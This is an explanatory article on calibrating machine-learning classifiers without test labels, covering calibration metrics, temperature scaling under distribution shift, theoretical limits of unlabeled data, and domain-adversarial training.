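# Calibrating models with unlabeled data from the test distribution

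## Calibration, temperature scaling and the assumption of a shared distribution

Calibration techniques that use unlabeled data correct a machine-learning model's stated confidence on new inputs without recorded correct answers. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as photographs or emails into classes, assigns a probability to each answer. It is calibrated when those probabilities match how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with probability 0.7 are correct. Developers normally test and correct calibration on labeled data, which are inputs paired with their correct answers. The correction is reliable only to the extent that those data resemble the inputs the model receives in use.

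Labels for new inputs are often slow or expensive to get, while unlabeled inputs accumulate as soon as a model is deployed. The techniques differ in what they use in place of the missing labels. Some take labeled data from an earlier setting and make it resemble the new data, by training or by reweighting. Others estimate the model's accuracy on the new inputs, or correct for a change in how common each class is. For language models, a more recent approach uses the confidence of a second, better-calibrated model.

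Calibration errors matter most when someone acts on a model's confidence. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, gives the example of medical imaging, where a physician reviews the images on which a model has low confidence. A wrong diagnosis made with high confidence does not get that review.

### Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy

Confidence is the probability that a model assigns to its own chosen answer. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

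P(answer is correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c from 0 to 1.

The probability on the left depends on the distribution, meaning how often each combination of input and label occurs. Calibration is therefore a property of a model and a distribution together, so the same model can be calibrated on one hospital's scans and badly overconfident on another's.

No finite sample contains enough answers at exactly 0.7132 to check the definition directly, so researchers group answers into bins of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, then averages these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the examples:

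ECE = Σ (examples in bin / all examples) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

Ten invented predictions in two bins show the arithmetic.

| Bin | Confidences | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.50, up to 0.75 | 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 | 0.625 | 2 of 4 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| above 0.75, up to 1.00 | 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.900 | 4 of 6 | 0.667 | 0.233 |

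The ECE is 0.4 × 0.125 + 0.6 × 0.233 = 0.19. The difference between overall confidence (0.79) and overall accuracy (0.60) is also 0.19, because both bins are overconfident. If all four answers in the lower bin had been right, overall accuracy would be 0.80, almost equal to the confidence of 0.79. But the ECE would rise to 0.29, because underconfidence in one bin does not cancel overconfidence in the other.

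ECE depends on the number of bins and where their edges fall. A useless model can also have an ECE of zero. For example, if it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who predicts "dry" with probability 0.7 every day has an ECE of zero. Many studies therefore also report two proper scoring rules, which are measures whose expected value is best when the predicted probabilities match the true ones.

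The Brier score is the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the outcome, written as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If a model gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first is correct, the score is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14. If the second is correct, it is 0.7² + 0.8² + 0.1² = 1.14. Some authors divide the score by the number of classes. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class, here 0.36 in the first case and 1.61 in the second. Lower is better for both. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) notes as drawbacks that NLL can overemphasize very small probabilities and that the Brier score responds little to the probabilities of rare events.

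Researchers disagree about which measure should be primary. Wang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, prefer ECE because the Brier score mixes accuracy with calibration. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, use the Brier score and NLL as their primary measures so that a constant, uninformative prediction cannot score well. The choice matters little when a correction leaves every answer unchanged, because any change in the Brier score then comes from the probabilities alone. It matters more in comparisons across distributions, where the Brier score can worsen because the model makes more mistakes.

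### Temperature scaling

A neural network first produces one raw score per class, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Temperature scaling inserts a single positive number T between the two steps:

probability of class k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

The procedure runs as follows.

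1. Train the network and freeze its weights.
2. Run it on labeled examples held out from training, and store the logits.
3. Find the T that minimizes the average NLL on those examples, −(1/n) Σ log(probability given to the correct class at temperature T).
4. In use, divide every new set of logits by that T.

Take a network that gives classes A, B and C the logits 4, 2 and 0.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
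| Logits | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Probabilities at T = 1 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Probabilities at T = 2 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

The model's answer is still A after dividing the logits by T, because dividing by a positive number keeps their order. The confidence falls from 0.867 to 0.665. A T above 1 lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it.

Whether T = 1 or T = 2 is better depends on the labels. Suppose every held-out example produces these same logits. If A is correct in 90% of cases and B in the other 10%, the average NLL is 0.343 at T = 1 and 0.508 at T = 2, so the unscaled network is better. If A is correct in two thirds of cases and B in the rest, the averages are 0.810 and 0.741, so T = 2 is better. The logits are identical in both situations, so step 3 needs labels, or something to replace them, to compute the loss it minimizes.

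Guo and colleagues introduced the method after finding that the more accurate networks of their day were also more overconfident. They argued that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower its training NLL further only by raising its confidence, and it continues to do so after the probabilities have stopped improving on new data. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, they measured an ECE of 0.165 before scaling and 0.013 after. A more flexible correction with a full matrix of parameters overfitted the 5,000 held-out images and raised the ECE to 0.255. A single temperature was enough because the network's overconfidence was nearly uniform.

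These figures depend on a condition stated in the same paper, that training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. A further condition, usually unstated, is that each input has exactly one correct label. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, points out that the objective assumes this even though human annotators often disagree. Dogah compared temperatures fitted to single labels with temperatures fitted to the full spread of human judgments, and scored both against that spread. The single-label temperatures did worse in all nine configurations, by an average Brier score of 0.003 on images and 0.079 on sentence pairs. Labels from the right distribution can therefore still miss part of the uncertainty.

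### Three distributions and three versions of the assumption

Calibration without test labels involves up to three distributions. Developers train or first calibrate the model on labeled data from the source distribution p. They then adjust its confidence using unlabeled inputs from the calibration distribution u. People use and judge the adjusted model on inputs from the test distribution q. For a classifier of skin photographs, p might be the labeled archive of a city hospital, u the unlabeled photographs that a rural clinic took in spring, and q the photographs that the clinic takes from summer onward. Work on domain adaptation, the transfer of a model from one setting to another, usually treats u and q as a single "target" distribution.

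Phrases such as "the calibration data match the test data" can then mean three different things.

| Setting | Task labels | Unlabeled inputs | What has to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration | yes, on the calibration data | none needed | p and q |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | yes, but only from p | yes, from u | u and q, plus a link between labels in p and labels in q |
| Label-free calibration of language models | none | yes, from u | u and q, plus a trustworthy substitute for labels |

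Ordinary calibration makes the most demanding assumption about the data, that the labeled examples come from q, but the fewest other assumptions. If this assumption holds, the fitted temperature is right for q up to sampling error, and we need no theory of how inputs relate to labels.

Unsupervised domain adaptation does not assume that p and q match. In the usual setting, as Wang and colleagues describe it, a developer has labeled examples from p and unlabeled inputs from q. The unlabeled inputs show which cases have become more common. To apply the old labels to q, Wang and colleagues assume that p(y|x) = q(y|x), so that an input x has the same probability of each label y in both settings. A method can still fail when u matches q perfectly, if the labels of similar inputs have changed.

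Recent methods for language models use no labeled examples of the task. Instead, the model learns to imitate the confidence of a second, better-calibrated reference model on unlabeled questions. These methods replace the assumed link between p and q with the assumption that the reference model's confidence is approximately correct on those questions.

Domain adaptation and the language-model methods both require u to match q, but the match is not sufficient for either, because unlabeled inputs alone do not determine how often the answers are right. The match can also fail over time. If the clinic's summer photographs differ from its spring ones, an adjustment made in spring is fitted to inputs the model no longer receives.

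### Covariate, label and concept shift

Two distributions over inputs and labels can differ in several ways, and the literature has names for three of them.

Covariate shift changes how often each input occurs but not the probability of each label given an input. A spam filter trained on office workers' mail and then used for students' mail processes more messages about lectures and fewer about invoices, but the probability that any particular message is spam stays the same.

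Label shift changes how common the classes are but not the distribution of inputs within each class. In winter, the share of a doctor's patients who have influenza might rise from 5% to 30%, while its symptoms stay the same. The correct confidence for a given input still changes. If 80% of patients with influenza cough and 20% of the others do, a patient who coughs has influenza with probability 0.17 when the share is 5% and 0.63 when it is 30%.

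Concept shift changes the probability of a label given the input. For example, the question "Who is the prime minister?" can have a different correct answer after an election, even though the input is the same. Of the three kinds of shift, only this one cannot be detected from the inputs alone.

The distinction matters in practice because each remedy assumes a particular kind of shift. Afrin and Shihab tested this with judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. They altered real grading records so that only one kind of shift was present at a time. Under pure label shift, a correction that re-estimates the class frequencies from unlabeled scores lowered the average Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214. Under pure concept shift, reweighting left the score at about 0.31, whether or not it used the true weights. When the judges moved between real tasks, such as from arithmetic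 problems to reading comprehension, the class-frequency correction raised the Brier score by 0.023 on average and did harm in 49% of the transfers. Real changes of task evidently do not fit into a single textbook category.

### What happens to a temperature when the data move

The 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues at Google and DeepMind is the standard reference on how ordinary calibration fails under shift. They fitted each temperature on unshifted validation data and tested it on increasingly altered data. They altered images from CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five intensities each. They also tested a model of advertisement clicks on the Criteo dataset of 37 million examples, simulating change over time by replacing a growing share of the categorical entries with random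 ones.

For each dataset, they reported quartiles of ECE across all the shifted versions. Each cell in the table below gives the value without scaling, then the value with scaling.

| Dataset | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.057 → 0.022 | 0.127 → 0.049 | 0.288 → 0.180 |
| ImageNet | 0.057 → 0.031 | 0.102 → 0.072 | 0.164 → 0.129 |
| Criteo | 0.041 → 0.055 | 0.097 → 0.113 | 0.135 → 0.149 |

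On both image datasets, the network with temperature scaling remained better calibrated under shift than the unscaled one, so the image results don't justify the common claim in later papers that the benchmark proves temperature scaling fails under shift. Scaling did remove a smaller share of the error on harder versions of the data, falling on ImageNet from 46% at the 25th percentile to 21% at the 75th. An ECE of 0.180 on the harder versions of CIFAR-10 is far too high for anyone who relies on the probabilities. On the advertising data, scaling made calibration worse at every quartile. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks (ten here), were better calibrated under shift on images, with 75th-percentile ECEs of 0.110 on CIFAR-10 and 0.053 on ImageNet.

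Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms this limit and adds cases in which temperature scaling has no effect or makes calibration worse. The outcome depends largely on whether the model was overconfident or underconfident before the shift. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer image networks, unlike those of 2017, are underconfident on unshifted ImageNet. Temperature scaling corrected this well, lowering ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. But correcting underconfidence requires a T below 1, which raises confidence on all images, including corrupted ones. Corruption reduces accuracy more than it reduces confidence, so an underconfident network becomes better calibrated as corruption increases if it is left unscaled, but becomes overconfident if it has been scaled. For EVA, another newer network, scaling increased the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth of five corruption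 levels and by 0.034 at the fifth.

If a model is already nearly calibrated on the data used to fit the temperature, scaling changes its confidence little, on that data or on shifted data. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 pretrained image networks on satellite and aerial photographs, with temperatures fitted on 400 clear images per dataset. The average ECE on clear images was already low, about 0.036. Under simulated cloud of medium severity, the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial imagery had an ECE of 0.400 without scaling and 0.403 with it.

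Corruption may even be a fairly mild test, because corrupted images tend to lower a network's confidence somewhat. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained networks to recognize broad categories from some of their subtypes and tested them on others. For example, a network might learn "vehicle" from cars and airplanes and then be shown a ship. On 25 broad ImageNet categories, the accuracy of a standard 50-layer network fell from 91% to 61%, but its average confidence fell only from 93% to 82%, and its ECE rose from 0.025 to 0.217. Corruptions chosen to reduce accuracy by the same amount lowered confidence by 17.3 percentage points on average, compared with 9.9 for the unfamiliar subtypes. Temperatures fitted on the familiar subtypes narrowed the calibration gap but did not close it.

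The pattern extends beyond photographs. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) reviews calibration methods for networks that process graphs, such as papers linked by citations, and concludes that all of them share temperature scaling's weakness when the test distribution shifts.

Calibration under real-world shifts can be improved somewhat. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 networks on eight tasks with changes of scanner, location or laboratory staining. Networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch. For single networks, adding a small set of unrelated texture photographs, about a tenth the size of the calibration set, when fitting the temperature also helped. On several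 datasets this gain came with worse calibration on unshifted data, so whether to add the photographs depends on how much shift a developer expects.

Results for language-model judges are also mixed. Afrin and Shihab fitted temperatures on one task and applied them to another, for eight judges and eight tasks. The average ECE fell from 0.393 to 0.281, which is still large, and the Brier score was worse than with no correction in 13% of the transfers. Temperatures fitted on just 16 labeled examples from the test task gave an ECE of 0.254 and worsened the Brier score in 9% of cases. With only 24 test items per task, the uncertainty intervals for these two rates overlap almost entirely (2–26% and 0–24%), so it is plausible but unproven that using the 16 labels makes harm less likely.

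## What unlabeled test inputs can and cannot reveal about calibration

Unlabeled test inputs show how confident a model is on the test distribution, but not how often it is right. By running the model on enough of these inputs, a developer can estimate its average confidence, the share of answers in each confidence bin, and how any temperature would change both. Computing the expected calibration error (ECE) also requires the accuracy in each bin, which depends on the missing labels.

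Take a model that chooses between two classes and gives its answer a probability of 0.8 on every test input. The table shows three accuracies it might have and the temperature that would calibrate it in each case.

| Accuracy | ECE | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 1 |
| 65% | 0.15 | 2.24 |
| 50% | 0.30 | as large as possible |

The inputs, logits and confidences are identical in all three rows, so the developer can't determine from them which row is true. Collecting more unlabeled inputs doesn't help, because the developer already knows the distribution of confidence exactly.

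Unlabeled inputs alone can never show that a single model is miscalibrated, because the true labels could occur with exactly the probabilities the model gives, which would make it perfectly calibrated. Evidence of miscalibration has to come from elsewhere, such as labeled source data, knowledge of the class frequencies, or a second model.

### Why labeled source data are not enough

Labeled source data help only if the developer also assumes something about how the source and test distributions are related. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that even when the developer knows the source distribution p(x, y) and the distribution of test inputs q(x) exactly, they can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the test distribution if and only if p(x, y), q(x) and the assumptions about the shift leave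 exactly one possible q(y|x).

If only one q(y|x) is possible, the developer can combine it with q(x) to compute any classifier's accuracy. If two candidates, q₁(y|x) and q₂(y|x), fit everything the developer knows but differ on some test inputs, then the accuracy of some classifiers can't be determined. With classes 0 and 1, one such classifier answers 0 wherever q₁ gives class 1 a higher probability than q₂ does, and 1 wherever q₁ gives it a lower one. It is wrong more often under q₁ than under q₂ on all these inputs, so the differences add up. For example, the candidates might differ on 40% of the test inputs, where q₁ gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 and q₂ gives it 0.3. The classifier answers 0 on those inputs and is right on 10% of them under q₁ and 70% under q₂. Its overall accuracy therefore differs by 24 percentage points between the candidates, and the developer can't tell from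 the data which candidate is correct.

The proof uses a classifier chosen to suit the two candidates. For another classifier the differences might cancel, so a method can still work well on many real networks and shifts. But no method can work for every classifier and every shift, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy estimator must fail in some cases. Calibration is no easier to determine than accuracy, because averaging the accuracy in each confidence bin, weighted by bin size, gives the overall accuracy.

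Knowing that the shift is either a covariate shift or a label shift is still not enough to determine calibration from unlabeled inputs. Garg and colleagues show this with two overlapping bell curves, and the influenza example from the previous section shows it too. When 5% of a doctor's patients have influenza, 23% of all patients cough. A model calibrated on those patients predicts "no influenza" for everyone, with confidence 0.83 for patients who cough and 0.99 for the rest. Later, 38% of patients cough. This could be a label shift caused by an influenza outbreak. It could also be a covariate shift, because a neighboring practice may have begun to refer its coughing patients, who are as likely to have influenza as earlier coughing patients were.

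| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who cough | 38% | 38% |
| Model's average confidence | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Chance of influenza with a cough | 17% | 63% |
| Chance of influenza without a cough | 1% | 10% |
| Model's accuracy | 93% | 70% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.23 |

The developer can observe only the first two rows. The model needs no correction under covariate shift, but its confidence is far too high under label shift, so a method that is right in one column is wrong in the other.

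### Assumptions that restore an answer

Three assumptions allow a developer to calculate at least part of what is missing.

| Assumption | What becomes computable | Can unlabeled data refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, and every test input can also occur in the source data | accuracy in every bin, hence ECE and the best temperature | the overlap partly, the unchanged labels never |
| Label shift, with an invertible confusion matrix | the new class frequencies, and from them the same quantities | sometimes |
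| A reference model calibrated on the test inputs | the accuracy of the reference at each confidence level, and limits on the accuracy of the other model | not alone; a conflict shows only that one of the two models is miscalibrated |

#### Covariate shift with overlapping support

Under covariate shift, q(y|x) equals p(y|x), so the developer can learn how test labels depend on inputs from the labeled source data. Weighting each source example by q(x)/p(x), the ratio of its input's test density to its source density, lets the developer compute any average over the test distribution that involves labels. These averages include the NLL at every temperature, so the developer can find the temperature that true test labels would have given. The calculation covers only inputs that can occur in the source data, since p(y|x) is undefined for the rest.

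The inputs do not always have to overlap. Garg and colleagues note that overlap in some set of features is enough, provided those features contain everything relevant to the label and the probability of each label given the features stays the same. Two hospitals never produce the same scan pixel for pixel, but their scans may share such features.

The covariate shift assumption places almost no constraint on the test labels when the source and test inputs don't overlap. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which source and test inputs alternate along a line, like odd and even house numbers. All source inputs have the label 0 and all test inputs have the label 1. The assumption holds automatically because no input occurs in both distributions. The two sets of inputs look almost the same to any test that compares how many fall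 in each interval, yet the best classifier for the source data is wrong on nearly every test input. No algorithm can avoid this problem, because the available data would be the same if all the test inputs had the label 0. Any classifier's error rates on the test inputs under these two labelings add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or higher.

Even with overlap, the amount of data needed can be impractically large. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) studies covariate shift in a case where every input is at least half as common in the source data as in the test data. Half of a large set of possible inputs are labeled 0 and the other half 1. The source data cover both halves, but the test inputs all come from one of them. The learner knows that all test inputs have the same label, so a single labeled test example would reveal the label for all of them.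 Without one, the learner has to find an input that appears in both the labeled source sample and the unlabeled test sample. As in the birthday problem, a shared input becomes likely only when the samples are about as large as the square root of the number of possible inputs.

The bound that Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives for this result is

source examples + test inputs ≥ √((1 − 2(ε + δ)) × number of possible inputs),

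where ε is the error rate the learner may have and δ is the chance that it fails to reach it. For black-and-white images of 20 by 20 pixels, with ε and δ both 0.1, this comes to more than 10⁶⁰ examples. The result applies directly to calibration. A model that always answers 1 is right on every test input or on none, and with smaller samples a developer cannot reliably find out which.

Real data are usually easier to handle than this, because similar inputs tend to have similar labels. Ben-David describes a finite-sample guarantee that assumes class boundaries run through regions with few inputs. A learner can then give each test input the label of its nearest source example, although the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of input dimensions grows. Ben-David and Urner also found settings where unlabeled test inputs provably help. The total sample still has to be large, but most of it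 can be unlabeled, and the learner needs only as many labeled examples as ordinary learning requires.

Unlabeled data can cast doubt on the overlap between source and test inputs, for instance when many test images come from a scanner that appears nowhere in the source archive. They cannot refute the assumption that labels follow the same rule in both distributions, because that assumption is compatible with any set of overlapping inputs. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) concludes that checking it takes labeled data from both distributions. Ben-David and colleagues show how much a wrong assumption can matter, using two tasks with the same source data and the same unlabeled test inputs. In one task, the test labels follow the source rule, and a classifier trained on reweighted source data approaches zero error while one trained on the unweighted data is always wrong.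 In the other, the test labels are reversed, so the reweighted classifier's error approaches 100% and the unweighted classifier is always right.

#### Label shift with an invertible confusion matrix

Under label shift, the inputs within each class look the same as before, so the test inputs are a blend of known ingredients in unknown proportions. With the cough rates of 80% and 20% from the influenza example, the new share π of patients with influenza has to satisfy

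0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.38,

which gives π = 0.30. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability of influenza for each patient, and from this the developer can compute the model's accuracy at each confidence level.

With more classes, the developer uses the confusion matrix, which records how often the model gives each answer to members of each class in the source data. The equations have a single solution if the matrix is invertible, meaning that no class has a pattern of answers that a combination of other classes could reproduce. The method works even if the model is badly calibrated, as long as its answers distinguish the classes. Every class in the test data must also occur in the source data, so the method cannot handle a new disease.

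If the matrix is barely invertible, small sampling errors cause large errors in the estimate of π. An error of 3 percentage points in the share of patients who cough changes the estimate by 5 points, but it would change it by 75 points if 52% of influenza patients and 48% of the others coughed. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) points out that the developer can assess this sensitivity in advance by using labeled source data alone to estimate the matrix's smallest singular value (a measure of how close it is to having no inverse).

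Unlabeled data can sometimes refute label shift. If 85% of patients coughed, no share of influenza patients could explain it, so something about the symptoms must have changed. *Quantification under prior probability shift* (2018) presents a statistical test of this kind for two classes, which checks whether the model's scores on the test inputs could be a blend of its scores for each class in the source data. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* suggests a similar comparison using kernel two-sample tests, which check whether two sets of inputs could come from the same distribution.

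Passing such a test does not confirm the assumption. A cough rate of 38% passes easily, but the referrals from the neighboring practice would also produce it. Another kind of test checks whether the class frequencies have changed, but *Quantification under prior probability shift* notes that the standard versions assume label shift. Covariate shift and label shift can also both be wrong, because both fail when an unrecorded factor affects the inputs and the labels together, as *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* warns.

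#### A reference model that is calibrated on the test inputs

A developer may instead have a reference model known to be calibrated on the test inputs, so its probabilities match how often each outcome occurs. The developer then needs no labeled source data, but learns these frequencies only for groups of inputs to which the reference model assigns different probabilities.

*Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with forecasts of whether an investment will double in value. The reference model always gives a probability of 50%. The primary model, whose calibration is in question, gives 10% for half the cases and 70% for the other half. If the reference model is calibrated, half the investments double, so the primary model cannot be calibrated, because its forecasts average 40%.

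This does not determine the right probabilities. The true frequencies in the two groups must average 50%, but they could be 30% and 70%, in which case only the 10% forecasts are wrong, or 50% in both, in which case all the forecasts are wrong. The constraint still allows a correction that is guaranteed to lower the primary model's loss whichever frequencies are true, although the model may remain miscalibrated.

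A reference forecast that distinguishes more cases leaves less uncertainty about the true frequency behind each primary forecast. If cases with the same reference forecast always get the same primary forecast, the developer can compute all of these frequencies exactly.

When two models contradict each other, unlabeled data do not show which one is wrong. If the primary model were the calibrated one, 40% of the investments would double and the reference would be wrong. Agreement also proves little, because two models that both output 0.8 on every input agree even if both are right only half the time. Kong and colleagues therefore rely on prior knowledge to justify the choice of reference, and suggest checking it against a small labeled sample where one is available. They also prove a version of the guarantee for an imperfect reference, with a penalty that grows with the reference's calibration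 error.

### How many labels settle the question

Labeled examples from the test distribution remove the ambiguity without any assumption about the shift, and a few dozen are often enough to estimate overall accuracy. Suppose the model whose confidence is always 0.8 answers 50 randomly chosen test inputs. It would get about 40 right, give or take 3, if its accuracy were 80%, but only about 25, give or take 4, if its accuracy were 50%.

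Making a model reliable in each class separately takes far more labels. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) calculated how many are needed for prediction sets, which are lists of plausible labels returned instead of a single answer. The model scores how badly each label fits the input, and the set includes every label whose score is below the threshold for its class. For each class, the set should include the correct label for at least 90% of that class's inputs, so the right threshold is the 90th percentile of the scores that the class's true members receive. Like calibration, this depends on the relationship between scores and true labels in the test data.

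Han and colleagues proved that source labels and unlimited unlabeled test inputs do not determine these thresholds if the shift is unrestricted. Their proof uses two regions of inputs, A and B. Some inputs in B belong to a class whose label fits badly everywhere in A. In one world, no input in A belongs to the class, so a low threshold is enough. In the other, every input in A belongs to it, so the threshold has to be higher. The unlabeled data are the same in both worlds, so a rule that is safe in both has to include the label for most of A, even when it is never correct there. If A contains 20% of all inputs and the class's members in B make up another 5%, a safe rule includes the label for at least 87.5% of A. In the first world, this adds an average of 0.175 useless labels per set.

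A rule that always returns every label is safe without any test labels, but it is useless. Han and colleagues therefore asked how many labels a developer needs for thresholds that are both safe and informative. With K classes and coverage allowed to exceed 90% by at most η, the number of labels per class grows in proportion to

log K / η²,

and the total is K times as large. Halving the tolerance η thus quadruples the number of labels, while adding classes raises the number per class only slowly. Han and colleagues proved that their procedure achieves this rate and that, in the worst case, no method using a fixed number of labels per class can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

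For 90% coverage in all classes at once, with 95% confidence, the procedure can't exclude any labels until it has at least 74 labeled examples per class with 60 classes (4,440 in total), or 91 per class with 345 classes (31,395 in total). Setting the thresholds precisely takes many more examples. By a simple formula in the proof, about 6,200 per class are enough to keep coverage between 90% and 95% in all 60 classes, although an exact calculation would give a smaller number.

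These figures apply when the developer can choose how many examples of each class to label. If the inputs to label arrive at random, the number of labels needed depends on the rare classes. Collecting 74 examples of a class that makes up 0.1% of the inputs takes about 74,000 labels on average. Han and colleagues simulated labeling 31,395 randomly drawn inputs from 345 classes, where the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest. On average, 59% of the classes still had too few examples for an informative threshold.

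Thresholds set from a small labeled test sample can also do worse than thresholds set from good source data. In an experiment on recognizing 60 human actions performed by new people, thresholds from source labels gave an average coverage of 0.793 in the weakest tenth of the classes. Thresholds from 19 test labels per class, set without the safety guarantee, gave 0.757, and it took about 42 labels per class for them to do better than the source thresholds. Adding the guarantee made the prediction sets 4.4 times as large with 79 labels per class and 2.25 times as large with 149.

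However, the source thresholds failed when Han and colleagues applied the action recognizer to recordings from a different sensor, where the sets contained the correct label for only 49% of the inputs. Nothing in the source thresholds indicated in advance that they would nearly meet the goal for new people but miss it by so much for the new sensor.

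## Domain-adversarial training and its effect on confidence

Domain-adversarial training trains a network on labeled source data and unlabeled inputs from the test distribution, called the "target". The network learns the task from the source labels and also learns to represent source and target inputs so similarly that a second classifier can't tell them apart. The method is meant to raise accuracy on the target and often does, but the network can also become more overconfident there.

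### The bound behind the method

The method grew out of a theorem about error rates. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a family of two-class classifiers, such as all networks with a given architecture. For every classifier h in the family, they prove that

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ × divergence + best joint error.

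The source error can be estimated from labeled source data. The divergence measures how much the source and target inputs differ, based on how often two classifiers in the family disagree on each. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers, between the disagreement rate on source inputs and the rate on target inputs. Estimating it takes no labels. The best joint error is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the family achieves. A developer can't measure it without target labels.

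For example, if the source error is 5%, half the divergence is 10 percentage points and the best joint error is 4%, then the target error is at most 19%.

The proof compares h with the classifier that has the best joint error, written h*.

1. If h is wrong on a target input, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which they disagree on target inputs.
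2. By the definition of the divergence, they disagree on target inputs at most half the divergence more often than on source inputs.
3. They can disagree on a source input only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors.

Adding these up gives the bound. Estimating the divergence from samples adds another term to the bound for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of unlabeled inputs grows.

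If the best joint error is large, no classifier in the family does well on both distributions, and source labels are a poor guide to target labels. Ben-David and colleagues regard a small best joint error as the relevant case for domain adaptation, but unlabeled data can't confirm that the error is small. The bound also depends only on the labels the model predicts, not on its confidence. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten would make it far more confident without changing any term in the bound.

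A domain discriminator provides the estimate of the divergence. The developer labels source inputs 0 and target inputs 1, trains a classifier to separate them, and measures its error rate e on held-out inputs from both groups in equal numbers. The estimate is

2 × (1 − 2e).

A discriminator that does no better than chance (e = 0.5) gives 0, one with an error rate of 20% gives 1.2, and a perfect one gives the maximum of 2. This is an approximation because finding the best possible discriminator is usually infeasible. It can be too low, because a better discriminator might have found differences that the trained one missed.

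### Training the features against a discriminator

If the divergence between the raw inputs is large, the network can try to find features in which it is small. Ajakan, Germain and colleagues (2014), in *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks*, did this for networks with one hidden layer. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, extended the method, known as DANN, to deep networks. It has three parts:

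- The feature extractor turns an input into a list of numbers, its features.
- The label predictor turns the features into class probabilities.
- The domain discriminator estimates from the same features whether the input came from the source or the target.

In their image experiments, Ganin and colleagues trained on batches of 128 images. Each training step runs as follows.

1. Draw 64 labeled source images and 64 unlabeled target images, and compute the features of all 128.
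2. Compute the label loss, which is the NLL of the correct class, on the source images only.
3. Compute the domain loss, which is the NLL of the correct domain, on all the images.
4. Adjust the label predictor to lower the label loss and the discriminator to lower the domain loss.
5. Adjust the feature extractor to lower the label loss and raise the domain loss.

A single formula describes both goals:

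E = average label loss on source − λ × (average domain loss on source + average domain loss on target).

Training adjusts the feature extractor and label predictor to reduce E, and the discriminator to increase it. The goal is a saddle point, where changing only the first two or only the discriminator brings no further improvement. The weight λ sets the tradeoff in the feature extractor between performance on the source task and similarity of features across the domains.

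Step 5 is the unusual one. With learning rate μ, label loss L_y and domain loss L_d, the feature extractor's parameters θ_f change by

θ_f ← θ_f − μ (∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_d/∂θ_f).

Ordinary training software would add the two gradients, which would help the discriminator. Ganin and colleagues therefore put a gradient reversal layer between the features and the discriminator. The layer passes features forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back. Developers can add it to almost any network and train as usual.

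The skin-photograph classifier from the first section has labeled images from a city hospital and unlabeled ones from a rural clinic. If the clinic's photographs are darker, the discriminator learns to tell the two sources apart by brightness. The reversed gradient then pushes the feature extractor to stop encoding brightness. This helps if brightness is unrelated to the diagnosis, but does harm if brightness helps distinguish two diseases.

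Early in training, the discriminator's signal is mostly noise, so Ganin and colleagues increased λ gradually. With p as the share of training completed, they used

λ = 2 / (1 + exp(−10p)) − 1.

This gives 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 at the halfway point. The schedule applied only to the feature extractor, and the discriminator trained at full strength throughout.

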